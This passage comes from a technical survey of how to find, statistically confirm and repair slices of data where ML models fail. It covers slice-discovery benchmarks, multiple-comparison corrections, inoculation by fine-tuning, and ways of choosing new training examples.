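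c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z is the number the model assigns to an answer before converting these numbers to probabilities. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend. For cars largely hidden by trees there were too few examples to decide.

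The program uses only scores above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and takes the steepest slope. A hypothesis can fairly easily pass by chance, since one steep window is enough. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required a strong and statistically significant correlation. It gave almost the same result, with a combined measure of precision and recall of 0.78 instead of 0.77.

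*CB-SLICE* describes groups of a model's errors using concepts that the model itself predicts. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "male" or "blond hair", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. For each misclassified example, it alters one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the final prediction changes. It clusters the errors using the most influential concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that matter most for membership.

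Finding slices of data where a model fails can show whether it failed to recognise part of an input or recognised the parts but had seldom seen them in that combination. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the method found a slice in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the model recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Ninety per cent of the pictures with two 1s were coloured red, and the failures were among those that were not, so the model had seldom seen that combination of digits and colour. More examples of the digit 3 might help with the first slice, whereas the second needs more pairs of 1s that are not red.

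The method requires a suitable list of concepts and labelled examples of each. If the list omits snow, the method can't identify snow as the cause of a failure. It also requires a concept bottleneck model, whose failures may differ from those of the model that needs repair.

### Testing the methods on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the slices that a method should find in ordinary data, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted known slices in 1,235 test settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each slice was rare in training, contained many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the model could use as a shortcut.

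Some settings use real models trained on the altered data. These models may also fail on slices that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those slices gets no credit. Other settings therefore use simulated predictions, with the remaining errors scattered at random, which makes scoring fairer but the task less realistic.

The usual score is precision at 10. For each planted slice, one counts how many of the ten strongest members of each discovered slice belong to it, and the best match gives the score. By the criterion in the Domino paper, the method identified 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For slices in photographs, it ranked the exact name or a synonym first about 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the kind of slice.

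On photographs with trained models, using CLIP's features gave precision nearly 15 points higher than using the features of the classifier under test. The difference was much smaller for slices involving a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on the background has to represent it. For such slices in photographs, simply sorting examples by their true and predicted labels beat Domino's mixture model.

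Yu and colleagues compared their method with Domino on 886 public settings from the same benchmark:

| Planted slice | Precision at 10, Domino | Precision at 10, manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare in training | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Many wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

The method also scored best on manifold compactness, but that is weaker evidence because its algorithm maximises that quantity. Even with the improvement, an average of four to five of the ten strongest examples come from outside the planted slice.

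A high precision at 10 doesn't guarantee that a discovered slice matches the planted one. Purity is the share of the discovered slice that belongs to the planted slice, and completeness is the share of the planted slice that the discovered one contains. Suppose a planted slice has 200 examples. A discovered slice of 20 examples, all from the planted slice, has a purity of 100% and a completeness of 10%. Another of 400 examples, 180 of them from the planted slice, has a purity of 45% and a completeness of 90%. Both can have a perfect precision at 10, because it counts only the ten strongest members of each slice.

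*CB-SLICE* reports both precision at 10 and purity. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which background and species are correlated, the two measures rank Domino and HiBug2 in opposite orders:

| Method | Precision at 10 | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Domino's strongest examples mostly belonged to the planted slices, but most of its other examples did not. CB-SLICE has an advantage in purity because it sorts only misclassified examples, where the planted groups are over-represented. Every slice it forms therefore has an error rate of 100%. To apply the formal definition, one would have to add similar examples that the model got right.

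Results from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. *CB-SLICE* used different models and drew its validation set from the training data, where the failing groups are rare. This probably made those groups harder to find.

Taking the best match also favours methods that propose many slices. If a planted slice makes up 5% of the data, 3,666 random groups of ten will almost always include one with at least four examples from it. HiBug2 produced that many slices when Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran it on their own benchmark, in which experts had defined the slices from real errors of object detectors. GH-ESD kept only 102 hypotheses but still had higher precision at 10 (0.73 against 0.63). About 74% of its hypotheses matched an expert slice in meaning, compared with 36% for HiBug2, and they covered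 90% of the expert slices, compared with 71%.

The comparison of meanings is less reliable than precision at 10, because the same language model generated GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which descriptions matched. Slices can split or merge too, so the share of slices found depends on what counts as a match. The benchmark is also easier than ordinary data, because the researchers replaced all predictions outside the expert slices with correct ones.

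Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 by themselves, while those drawn from the photographs scored 0.21. GH-ESD therefore did best at finding failures that a well-informed person might have guessed.

### Asking a person about a few examples

A small amount of human judgement can make the search easier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London. The proposed program would look for other errors that might belong to the same slice, such as GPT-5's wrong answer that one should go south to get from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. A person would confirm that the two mistakes are similar, and the program would use the person's answer to choose its next question.

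The person labels whether an example belongs to the slice, rather than supplying the correct answer to the task as in ordinary active learning. The program trains a small classifier to predict membership and usually shows the person the examples with the least certain predictions.

The test used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. For a slice called "disagree", which is based on reactions to comments, the best classifier identified which comments belonged to the slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. Requesting labels for examples the classifier was uncertain about worked better than choosing examples at random or for variety.

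The number of labels needed varied widely. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% on the same slice. It reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the language model's internal state into many separate features. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because they contain recognisable words.

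The figure of 250 labels is optimistic, since it comes from the best test result and from a classifier that needed careful tuning. Its value also depends on the size of the slice. If 15% of comments belonged to the slice, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 85% of the time. People had already defined the groups used as slices, so the experiment shows how few labels are needed to mark out a suspected group but doesn't test whether the method finds unknown failures.

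### Where no validation data exists

None of these methods can measure a model's error rate on a combination that the validation set lacks. A validation set from the same source as the training data normally lacks held-out combinations such as red triangles, so slice discovery is better suited to combinations that are rare rather than absent.

The search can also miss rare combinations. A combination that makes up one in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a random validation set of 10,000. One that makes up one in 1,000 will have about ten examples in that set, far below SliceLine's minimum of 100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of the evaluation data limits the search. A language model can still propose "red triangles" as a hypothesis, but someone then has to collect or create the pictures to test it.

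Wrong labels in the validation set can also mislead the search. If the labellers made the same mistake as the model, such as calling every yellow star a circle, the model's answers count as correct and the search misses the failure. If the model is right and the labels are wrong, the search reports a failure that the model doesn't have.

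## Is a suspected failure real, and is missing data the cause?

A slice can have a high error rate by chance, and a search through many slices will probably turn up some that do. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of picture, and someone divides 10,000 validation pictures into 200 slices of 50. A slice will contain five errors on average, but it has a 0.94% chance of containing 11 or more, an error rate of at least 22%. The expected number of such slices is therefore 200 × 0.0094 ≈ 1.9, and the chance of at least one is about 85%. The model would seem to fail on each of them more than twice as often as usual, and a person who looked through the slice's 50 pictures might well find something they have in common.

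### Fresh data and stricter thresholds

The simplest check is to collect 50 new pictures for each suspicious slice. A false find has only a 0.94% chance of producing 11 or more errors again, while a slice with a true error rate of 30% has a 92% chance. New pictures also give a fairer estimate of a real failure's error rate. The original figure tends to be too high because the search picked the slice for its high error rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a clinical trial for the patients who benefited most, and *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) concludes that any valid estimate must correct for the search.

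If new data is unavailable, one can raise the threshold for counting a slice as a failure. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among 200 slices below 5%, a slice should count only if its result would occur by chance at most 0.05 / 200 = 0.025% of the time, which here means at least 15 errors out of 50. But a slice with a true error rate of 30% reaches 15 errors only 55% of the time, so this threshold misses almost half of such failures.

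Searching one part of the data and testing on another reduces the correction needed for multiple comparisons. If the search produces five candidates, one divides the significance threshold by five instead of 200, and 11 errors in 50 new pictures are enough to meet it. SubROC, by Siegl and colleagues, uses this design. It compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and label mix, so neither can explain the difference. Its correction limits the expected share of false finds among the reported slices, which is a looser standard than avoiding any false find.

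Comparing every pair among 20 subgroups takes 190 tests, and correcting for that many could hide large differences. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance on subgroups, instead compares each subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute, which takes only 20 tests. It also warns against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results.

### Setting the threshold with decoys

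*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a method that estimates from the data how large a difference in error rate chance can produce. An auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test examples, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the examples. If 30 of 80 questions are long, a decoy marks 30 questions at random, so any difference in error rate between marked and unmarked questions is due to chance.

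Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R of the properties and D of the decoys show a difference of at least τ in either direction. The estimated share of false finds at this threshold is

(L / K) × D / R

JANUS uses the smallest τ for which this share is at most 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, a threshold that six properties pass is acceptable if at most 12 decoys pass it, because (10/200) × 12/6 = 10%. The program then checks those six properties on separate examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

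Repantis and his co-authors first tried this on 160 questions about documents with linked tables. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, got 58 of them wrong. JANUS confirmed that six of ten properties were linked to the model's error rate. The strongest link was with the number of table lookups needed to get from a project's name to the answer. The model got 65% of questions wrong when this took three lookups, compared with 7.5% when it took one. Another confirmed property was having the relevant rows near the ends of the tables, which was linked to fewer errors.

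The other four were combinations that included the three lookups, and such combinations can be misleading. JANUS confirmed "three lookups and flattened tables", where the error rate was 57.5%. But the figures imply an error rate of 72.5% for three-lookup questions with ordinary tables, so flattening was not the problem. Someone who collected new examples only with flattened tables would have been relying on too narrow a description of the failure.

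On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 tested on LongBench v2. SliceLine, Sagadeeva and Boehm's search method, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. Such groups can easily be false positives. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points in the first half of the data. Only one property had a larger difference than 95% of decoys, and that difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half.

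Still, the results are weak evidence that the model has no systematic failures on these benchmarks. In simulated audits of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed differences about 80% of the time only when they reached 36 to 37 points in the MuSiQue setting and 46 to 47 in the LongBench v2 setting.

Decoys also showed no advantage over standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction that limits the expected share of false finds, selected the same six properties, and it selected none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors so that every find would be false. On LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials, against 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the rate for JANUS to 3.7%. Without the check on separate examples,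 the rates were higher, at 23.0% for JANUS and 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

### Does the description match the failure?

A slice can pass all these tests and still mislead people about what the model gets wrong. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, 2022) studied how well slices match real failures by building models whose failures they knew completely. They trained networks to detect squares in simple generated pictures, and mislabelled all training pictures of one to three chosen kinds. The networks then got nearly all pictures of those kinds wrong and 99% of the others right.

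A method had found a planted failure if its slices covered at least 80% of it, counting only slices that lay at least 80% inside it. Plumb and his co-authors also planted failures in models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both limits to 50%:

| Method | Failures found, generated pictures | False slices, generated pictures | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
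| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier criterion, the best method, PlaneSpot, missed about half of the planted failures in photographs. PlaneSpot is the researchers' own method and clusters pictures on a two-dimensional map of the model's features. The methods did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged the failures into one slice. Most also had more trouble with narrower, and therefore rarer, failures. The low shares of false slices make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the shares exclude models on which a method found nothing. These shares could not be calculated for photographs, where models can also have failures that nobody planted.

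In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested what people conclude from slices. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of photographs in which a network had to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the network's errors. For each slice, the students saw 20 photographs and described a group of photographs on which they thought the network did badly.

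The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. For 136 of the 180 descriptions, they found the minimum of 15 photographs:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
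| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The measure is noisy, because an accuracy of about 50% estimated from 15 photographs has a standard error of 13 points. The photographs also seem to come from the same collection that the algorithms searched, so some of a slice's own errors may have counted in favour of its description.

A slice's coherence barely predicted whether its description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. A description can fit the slice and still be wrong because a search for errors can leave out the many matching pictures that the model gets right, as in the earlier example of the cluster labelled "snow". The three students who saw the same slice all described the same group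 in only 25% of cases, and they described three different groups in 30%.

The remedy is to collect examples that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example in a dataset that matches a description. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, which are then tested on the complete slice. The labels also need checking, because in one audit 37 of 100 apparent failures had wrong labels. Discovery methods are still difficult to compare. *HiBug2* reports finding no standard procedure for evaluating them, partly because people label the same pictures differently.

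### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Even a confirmed failure doesn't show that the training data is at fault. The data may lack the right examples, or the model may be unable to learn the task, in which case collecting more would be a waste of effort. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test to tell these apart. They take a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set, fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, and measure its accuracy on both sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

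- The model now does well on both sets. The original training data probably had a gap.
- Accuracy hardly changes on either set. The model probably has a limitation that a few examples can't overcome.
- Accuracy on the original set falls. The two sets probably conflict in some way, for instance because the same phrase goes with different answers.

Most of their experiments concerned natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows results for ESIM, a network from before the era of large pretrained models:

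| Challenge set | What is different | Gap closed | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence | over 90% with 100 examples | stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence | over 90% with 100 examples | stays high |
| Spelling errors | misspelled words | little | unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | sentences that compare quantities | all of it with 100 examples | falls substantially |

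Liu and his co-authors also used Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with a misleading sentence added to each passage. Fine-tuning one model on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its performance on the original test by 7%.

### When success is misleading

The result on numerical reasoning looks too good, since a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 pairs of sentences. Liu and his co-authors found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of this set correctly. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer was "neither" for 95% of those. In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore the end of the passage. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, created a version with the sentences in each passage shuffled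 so that this wouldn't work.

The same doubt applies to the successes on word overlap and negation, because every challenge example contains the same added phrase. A network that learns to ignore "and true is true" may still rely too much on shared words in other examples.

The remedy is to test on examples that pose the same problem in a different form. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) did this with BERT, an early pretrained language model, by varying the sentence structure and the range of numbers between the fine-tuning and test examples. BERT's skill with "more than" and "less than" carried over poorly to number ranges outside its fine-tuning data, which a test with the same range would not have revealed. With pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", BERT could handle complex sentences in the test only after training on a wide variety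 of complex sentences.

Some repairs do pass harder tests. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, tested BERT on inferences that "not" reverses. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. BERT got 94.4% of such examples right without "not" and 2.2% with it. After fine-tuning on negated examples whose word pairs differed from those in the test, it got 90.0% of the negated test examples right. Its accuracy on the original test fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

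Geiger and his co-authors first tried adding a general collection that included about 18,000 sentence pairs with negation in both sentences to the original training data. This made almost no difference, whereas fewer than 1,202 targeted examples repaired most of the failure. So the training data probably lacked examples in which the right answer depends on "not" reversing the relation between two words, rather than examples of negation in general.

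The same experiment casts doubt on the third outcome. ESIM also learned the negated examples, improving from 39.4% to 96.2%, but its accuracy on the original test fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. Liu and colleagues' criteria would therefore attribute failures on the same challenge set to a gap in the data for BERT and a conflict for ESIM, so the damage must depend partly on how easily a network forgets. Skewed labels can also cause this damage, because a model trained on challenge examples that all have the answer "contradiction" can learn to give that answer to everything.

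Success on new words is only indirect evidence that a model has learned a general rule. Geiger and colleagues call this evidence weak, so they also altered BERT's internal representations to see how its answers changed. On large parts of the dataset, but not all of it, the changes matched a simple algorithm that finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if there is a "not".

### When failure is misleading

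Fine-tuning may fail to help because there were too few examples. HANS, a challenge set introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), tests whether models take account of word order. For example, "the lawyer saw the actor" doesn't imply "the actor saw the lawyer". *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations for BERT's poor results on HANS. BERT might not represent the grammar well enough, or it might represent the grammar but have been trained on too few examples showing that it matters for this task. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

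Researchers swapped subjects and objects in ordinary sentences and added the swapped sentences to a training set of 297,000 examples. With 101 added examples, BERT got 53% of the swapped sentences in HANS right, about the same as guessing. With 405, it got 100%. Someone who had stopped at 101 could have concluded that BERT could not learn to distinguish subjects from objects.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not among the added examples. Adding about 400 examples raised accuracy on sentences with relative clauses from 33% to 83%, and adding 1,215 raised accuracy on sentences with prepositional phrases from 41% to 89%. This supports the second explanation for those constructions, because memorising swapped sentences wouldn't help with them. However, accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and adding passive examples instead gave 1%. Min and colleagues suspect that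 BERT's representation of passives is weak, but acknowledge that many more examples might be enough.

Poor optimisation can have the same effect as too few examples. Liu and his co-authors stopped fine-tuning once accuracy on the original data had not improved for five passes through the challenge examples. This protects the original skill but may end training before the model has learned the new one. The number of examples needed also depends on the type of challenge. A hundred may be plenty for learning to ignore one fixed phrase, but they contain only a small fraction of possible misspellings. These doubts also apply to *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), which studied a model that judges whether a statement follows from a table. The model often ignored the relevant rows, and fine-tuning on altered examples didn't fix this and worsened its overall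 performance.

Training the same architecture on the original data plus plenty of varied challenge data is a stronger test of a model's limits than inoculation with a few hundred examples. Wiedemer and his co-authors did something similar with pictures of two sprites. A general-purpose network that failed on new combinations did well when its training examples came from all combinations. This rules out a lack of capacity as the cause of the failure, which inoculation can't do.

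These experiments all used models that are small and old by current standards, and fine-tuning a large language model many times is expensive. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) therefore puts the challenge examples in the prompt, with a description of the difficulty and worked solutions. If that removes the failure, the model could already do the task with suitable guidance, since its weights haven't changed, and a better prompt might be a cheaper repair than new training data. If the failure remains, fine-tuning might still work.

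## Which new examples should be collected?

Suppose a model fails on red triangles because its training data contains none, and there is enough money to label 160 new pictures. The pictures vary in colour, shape and background, with four values each. One could spend the money in three ways:

- Fill the failing slice. All 160 pictures show red triangles.
- Cover the missing pairs. Ten pictures of each of the 16 combinations in a covering array include ten red triangles and ten pictures of every other pair of values.
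- Sample broadly. The 160 pictures are a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use. If one input in a hundred is a red triangle, the sample will contain one or two.

Filling the slice gives the most evidence about red triangles, but it depends on having described the failure correctly. If the model also fails on blue squares, or if the real problem is red objects in snow, most of the new pictures will be the wrong ones. A broad sample requires no description but consists mostly of pictures the model already handles. Covering pairs requires listing the factors but not diagnosing the failure.

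Yu and colleagues compared filling the slice with random collection for their hair-colour network. They added the blond men from the validation set to the training data, along with a second slice they had found, non-blond women with vintage styles. They retrained three times with different random seeds. Filling the slices beat random collection on both of their measures, most clearly on worst-group accuracy, as expected if the slices were real failures. They did not compare filling the slices with covering pairs.

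Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, studied world models, which predict in video what will happen if, for example, a robot arm makes a certain move. A planner then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Regret is the amount by which its choice falls short of the best available action. Their collection rule sets a minimum share s for each action in each kind of scene and calculates how many clips are missing:

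deficit = n × max(0, s − p)

Here n is the number of training clips and p is the action's current share of them. With 10,000 clips of one kind of scene and a minimum share of 1%, an action with 30 clips has a deficit of 70, and one with none has a deficit of 100. The rule considers only neglected actions for which the model predicts a worse outcome than for its own plan, and divides new clips among them in proportion to their deficits. The new clips therefore test actions that the model rejects without evidence.

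Kim and colleagues base the rule on missing data rather than on the model's uncertainty, because a video generator's uncertainty can be low even for actions on which it has no data. The rule is part of a larger method that can also give rare clips more weight in training or generate more predictions before choosing an action. Given the same data, the full method had 10% to 25% lower regret than the best of several cautious planners, which score each action by a lower bound on its value. That comparison doesn't show how much the collection rule contributes.

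### A bound for robot instructions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested pair coverage directly in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. In their main task, a simulated robot arm has to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which gives 64 combinations. A network learned to imitate demonstrations produced by a motion-planning program.

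They start from an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the average loss on test tasks and on training tasks. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and pick one part of the instruction, lᵢ, such as the object. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

|gap| ≤ M × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

Each D adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2:

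- D₁ compares q(lᵢ) with p(lᵢ), or how often each object occurs.
- D₂ compares q(rest | lᵢ) with p(rest | lᵢ), or how often each pair of container and button goes with a given object.
- D₃ compares q(z, a | l) with p(z, a | l), or the situations z and actions a that go with a given complete instruction l.

The proof changes the training distribution into the test distribution in three steps, one for each factor in q(lᵢ) · q(rest | lᵢ) · q(z, a | l). Each step changes the average loss by at most M times the corresponding D.

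Suppose the test covers all 64 tasks equally, and training covers only the four that combine object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. Every object occurs equally often, so D₁ = 0. But each object occurs with only one of the 16 possible container-button pairs, so D₂ = (1 − 1/16) + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. With 16 well-chosen tasks, each object occurs with four of the 16 pairs, so D₂ = 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5.

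The bound on the gap is then 1.5M, but a loss between 0 and M can never produce a gap larger than M. The bound therefore shows where a gap can come from but not why 16 tasks might be enough, so the argument for pair coverage depends on the experiments.

### Sixteen tasks out of 64

Wang and colleagues first trained on sets of different sizes, with every object, container and button in each set and the same total number of demonstrations. Success on unseen tasks levelled off at about 16 of the 64 tasks. In a simpler version without buttons, it levelled off at about eight of 16. The loss shows the same change:

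| Training tasks | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

With training sets of the same size, the model was more likely to succeed at an unseen task if training had included more of the task's three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button). This effect was strongest with 12 or fewer training tasks.

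They then chose 16 tasks that contain each of the 48 pairs exactly once, the same design as the 16-picture covering array. After training on these, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. After training on all 64 tasks, it succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. With a small or medium number of demonstrations, the 16-task set did better than the full set, and the difference shrank as the number grew. Collecting a limited number of demonstrations from a quarter of the tasks was therefore no worse than collecting them from all 64. A random choice of 16 tasks contains about 33 of the 48 pairs on average. Such sets also seem to do well, so covering every pair may be unnecessary here.

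A small trial with human demonstrations found no gap between seen and unseen tasks, but it is less informative because the robot had hardly learned the seen ones. After training on nine of 27 tasks, it succeeded on 11.7% of attempts at the seen tasks and 13.0% at the unseen ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the network trained on four tasks, which had a success rate of 0.4% on the other 60. They fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate on those 60 rose to 54.7%. By then the network had seen each of them once, so they were no longer held-out combinations, but training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The network had probably learned to grasp, place and press from the four tasks, but not which part of the instruction controlled which movement.

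Fine-tuning also gave the clearest comparison between covering pairs and choosing at random. With 16 or 32 demonstrations, the 16-task design led to higher success on unseen tasks than the random sets did. But a network already trained on that design got worse after fine-tuning on one demonstration of every task, perhaps because it overfitted to the 64 demonstrations.

### When one part of an instruction depends on another

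In the button task, the right way to pick up an object doesn't depend on which button comes later. Wang and colleagues also designed a task in which the parts depend on each other. The robot has to put a first object in one container and a second object in another, but the instruction names only the second container. When the robot places the first object, it must avoid the named container, which it will need for the second.

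They trained the robot on 12 of 36 such tasks and varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and second container appeared in training. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put the first object in the reserved container. It succeeded more often on the training tasks, probably because there were more demonstrations for each pair. With only four pairs, it also became worse at grasping, perhaps because the network had learned to associate particular first objects with particular second objects.

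A training set can include every object and container and still lack the pairs that determine the right action. If the budget doesn't allow full pair coverage, the people collecting the data have to know which factors depend on each other and cover those pairs first. If the right action depended on three parts at once, even full pair coverage could leave gaps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may require covering larger combinations.

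Changing the network can replace some of this data, but only if the parts of the instruction are independent. Giving the policy only the current part removes D₂ from the bound. With a program that tracked the current stage, such a policy did well on unseen button tasks after training on few of them. In the two-container task, however, this policy doesn't receive the name of the second container while the robot places the first object. No training data can then teach it which container to avoid, and it failed to avoid that container more often than a policy that received the full instruction.

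### Set-difference coverage

A motion planner can demonstrate any task on request, but often the only source of new examples is a pool of unlabelled data. Active learning chooses which of these examples to label. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* bases the choice on set-difference coverage, the share of t-way combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

SDCCₜ(U, L) = |Uₜ \ Lₜ| / |Uₜ|

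Uₜ and Lₜ are the sets of t-way combinations in the unlabelled pool and the labelled data, and Uₜ \ Lₜ contains those found only in the pool. If the pool contains all 16 colour-shape pairs and the labelled data contains 12 of them, the proportion of the pool's pairs missing from the labelled data is 4/16 = 25%. The proportion of labelled pairs missing from the pool is zero, because the pool contains all 12.

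To choose individual examples, the program calculates a coverage density for each:

1. For each t from 1 to 6, list the t-way combinations in the labelled data.
2. For each example in the pool, count its t-way combinations that are not on the list.
3. Multiply each count by 1/t and add up the results.

Suppose the labelled data contains red objects in snow and triangles in snow, but no red triangles. A red triangle in snow scores 1/2 for the missing pair and 1/3 for the missing triple, for a total of 0.83. If the data did contain red triangles, but none in snow, the total would be 0.33. A purple triangle in snow, whose colour never occurs in the labelled data, would score 1 for the colour, 1/2 for each of the two pairs that include it, and 1/3 for the triple, for a total of 2.33.

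One version of the method labels the examples with the highest density. Another multiplies the density by an example's average similarity to the rest of the data, to avoid outliers. A third multiplies it by the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p. The experiments compared these with existing methods on six small public datasets. A random forest guided the selection where a method needed a model, and two other kinds of classifier then learned from the same examples. The scores below are medians over the datasets, on a scale where the worst method on a dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1:

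| Selection rule | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Coverage density | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Coverage density × similarity | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Coverage density × uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Coverage alone did worse than random sampling for two of the three classifiers. Coverage combined with uncertainty did well, especially when the examples were used to train a different classifier from the one that guided the selection. But the scale exaggerates the differences. With the random forest, every method came within 7% of the best on every dataset.

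Coverage alone may do badly partly because the program scores all the examples before it picks a batch, so a batch of 100 can consist largely of examples chosen for the same few missing combinations. The count also gives a rare but irrelevant combination as much weight as an important one.

Cody and colleagues found a similar problem with their rotated digits. They took a network trained on upright digits and fine-tuned it on images rotated by 60° to 90°. Accuracy didn't improve when they used only images with at least one pair of factor values that was missing from the original training data. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample made the sample less useful. But adding images from the same regions of the autoencoder's map, whether or not their pairs were missing, worked better than random sampling. They suggest that isolated unusual examples distort the boundary between classes,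 while neighbouring examples help connect them to the rest of the data.

This experiment measured average accuracy, so it could have missed an improvement on the unusual images. It would also be hard to repeat on truly unlabelled data, because two of the four factors (the digit and whether it has a closed loop) come from the label.

### Finding matching examples in a large pool

If the failing slice can be described in words, a search can find candidate examples. CLIP represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so a program can use it to rank a pool of photographs by how well they match "red triangle". If the slice is hard to put into words, a small classifier trained on a few hundred yes-or-no judgements can rank the pool instead. For text, the simplest method is to search for exact phrases.

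Searching the pool can save a lot of labelling even if the search is poor. If one picture in 10,000 shows a red triangle, someone who labels pictures at random will have to look at about a million to find 100. If one in five search results is right, they will have to look at only 500. But the results are not a random sample of the slice. A search based on CLIP may return large, centred triangles more often than others, and an exact phrase search misses every paraphrase, so the new examples may leave out the cases on which the model does worst.

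### Repair text for a language model

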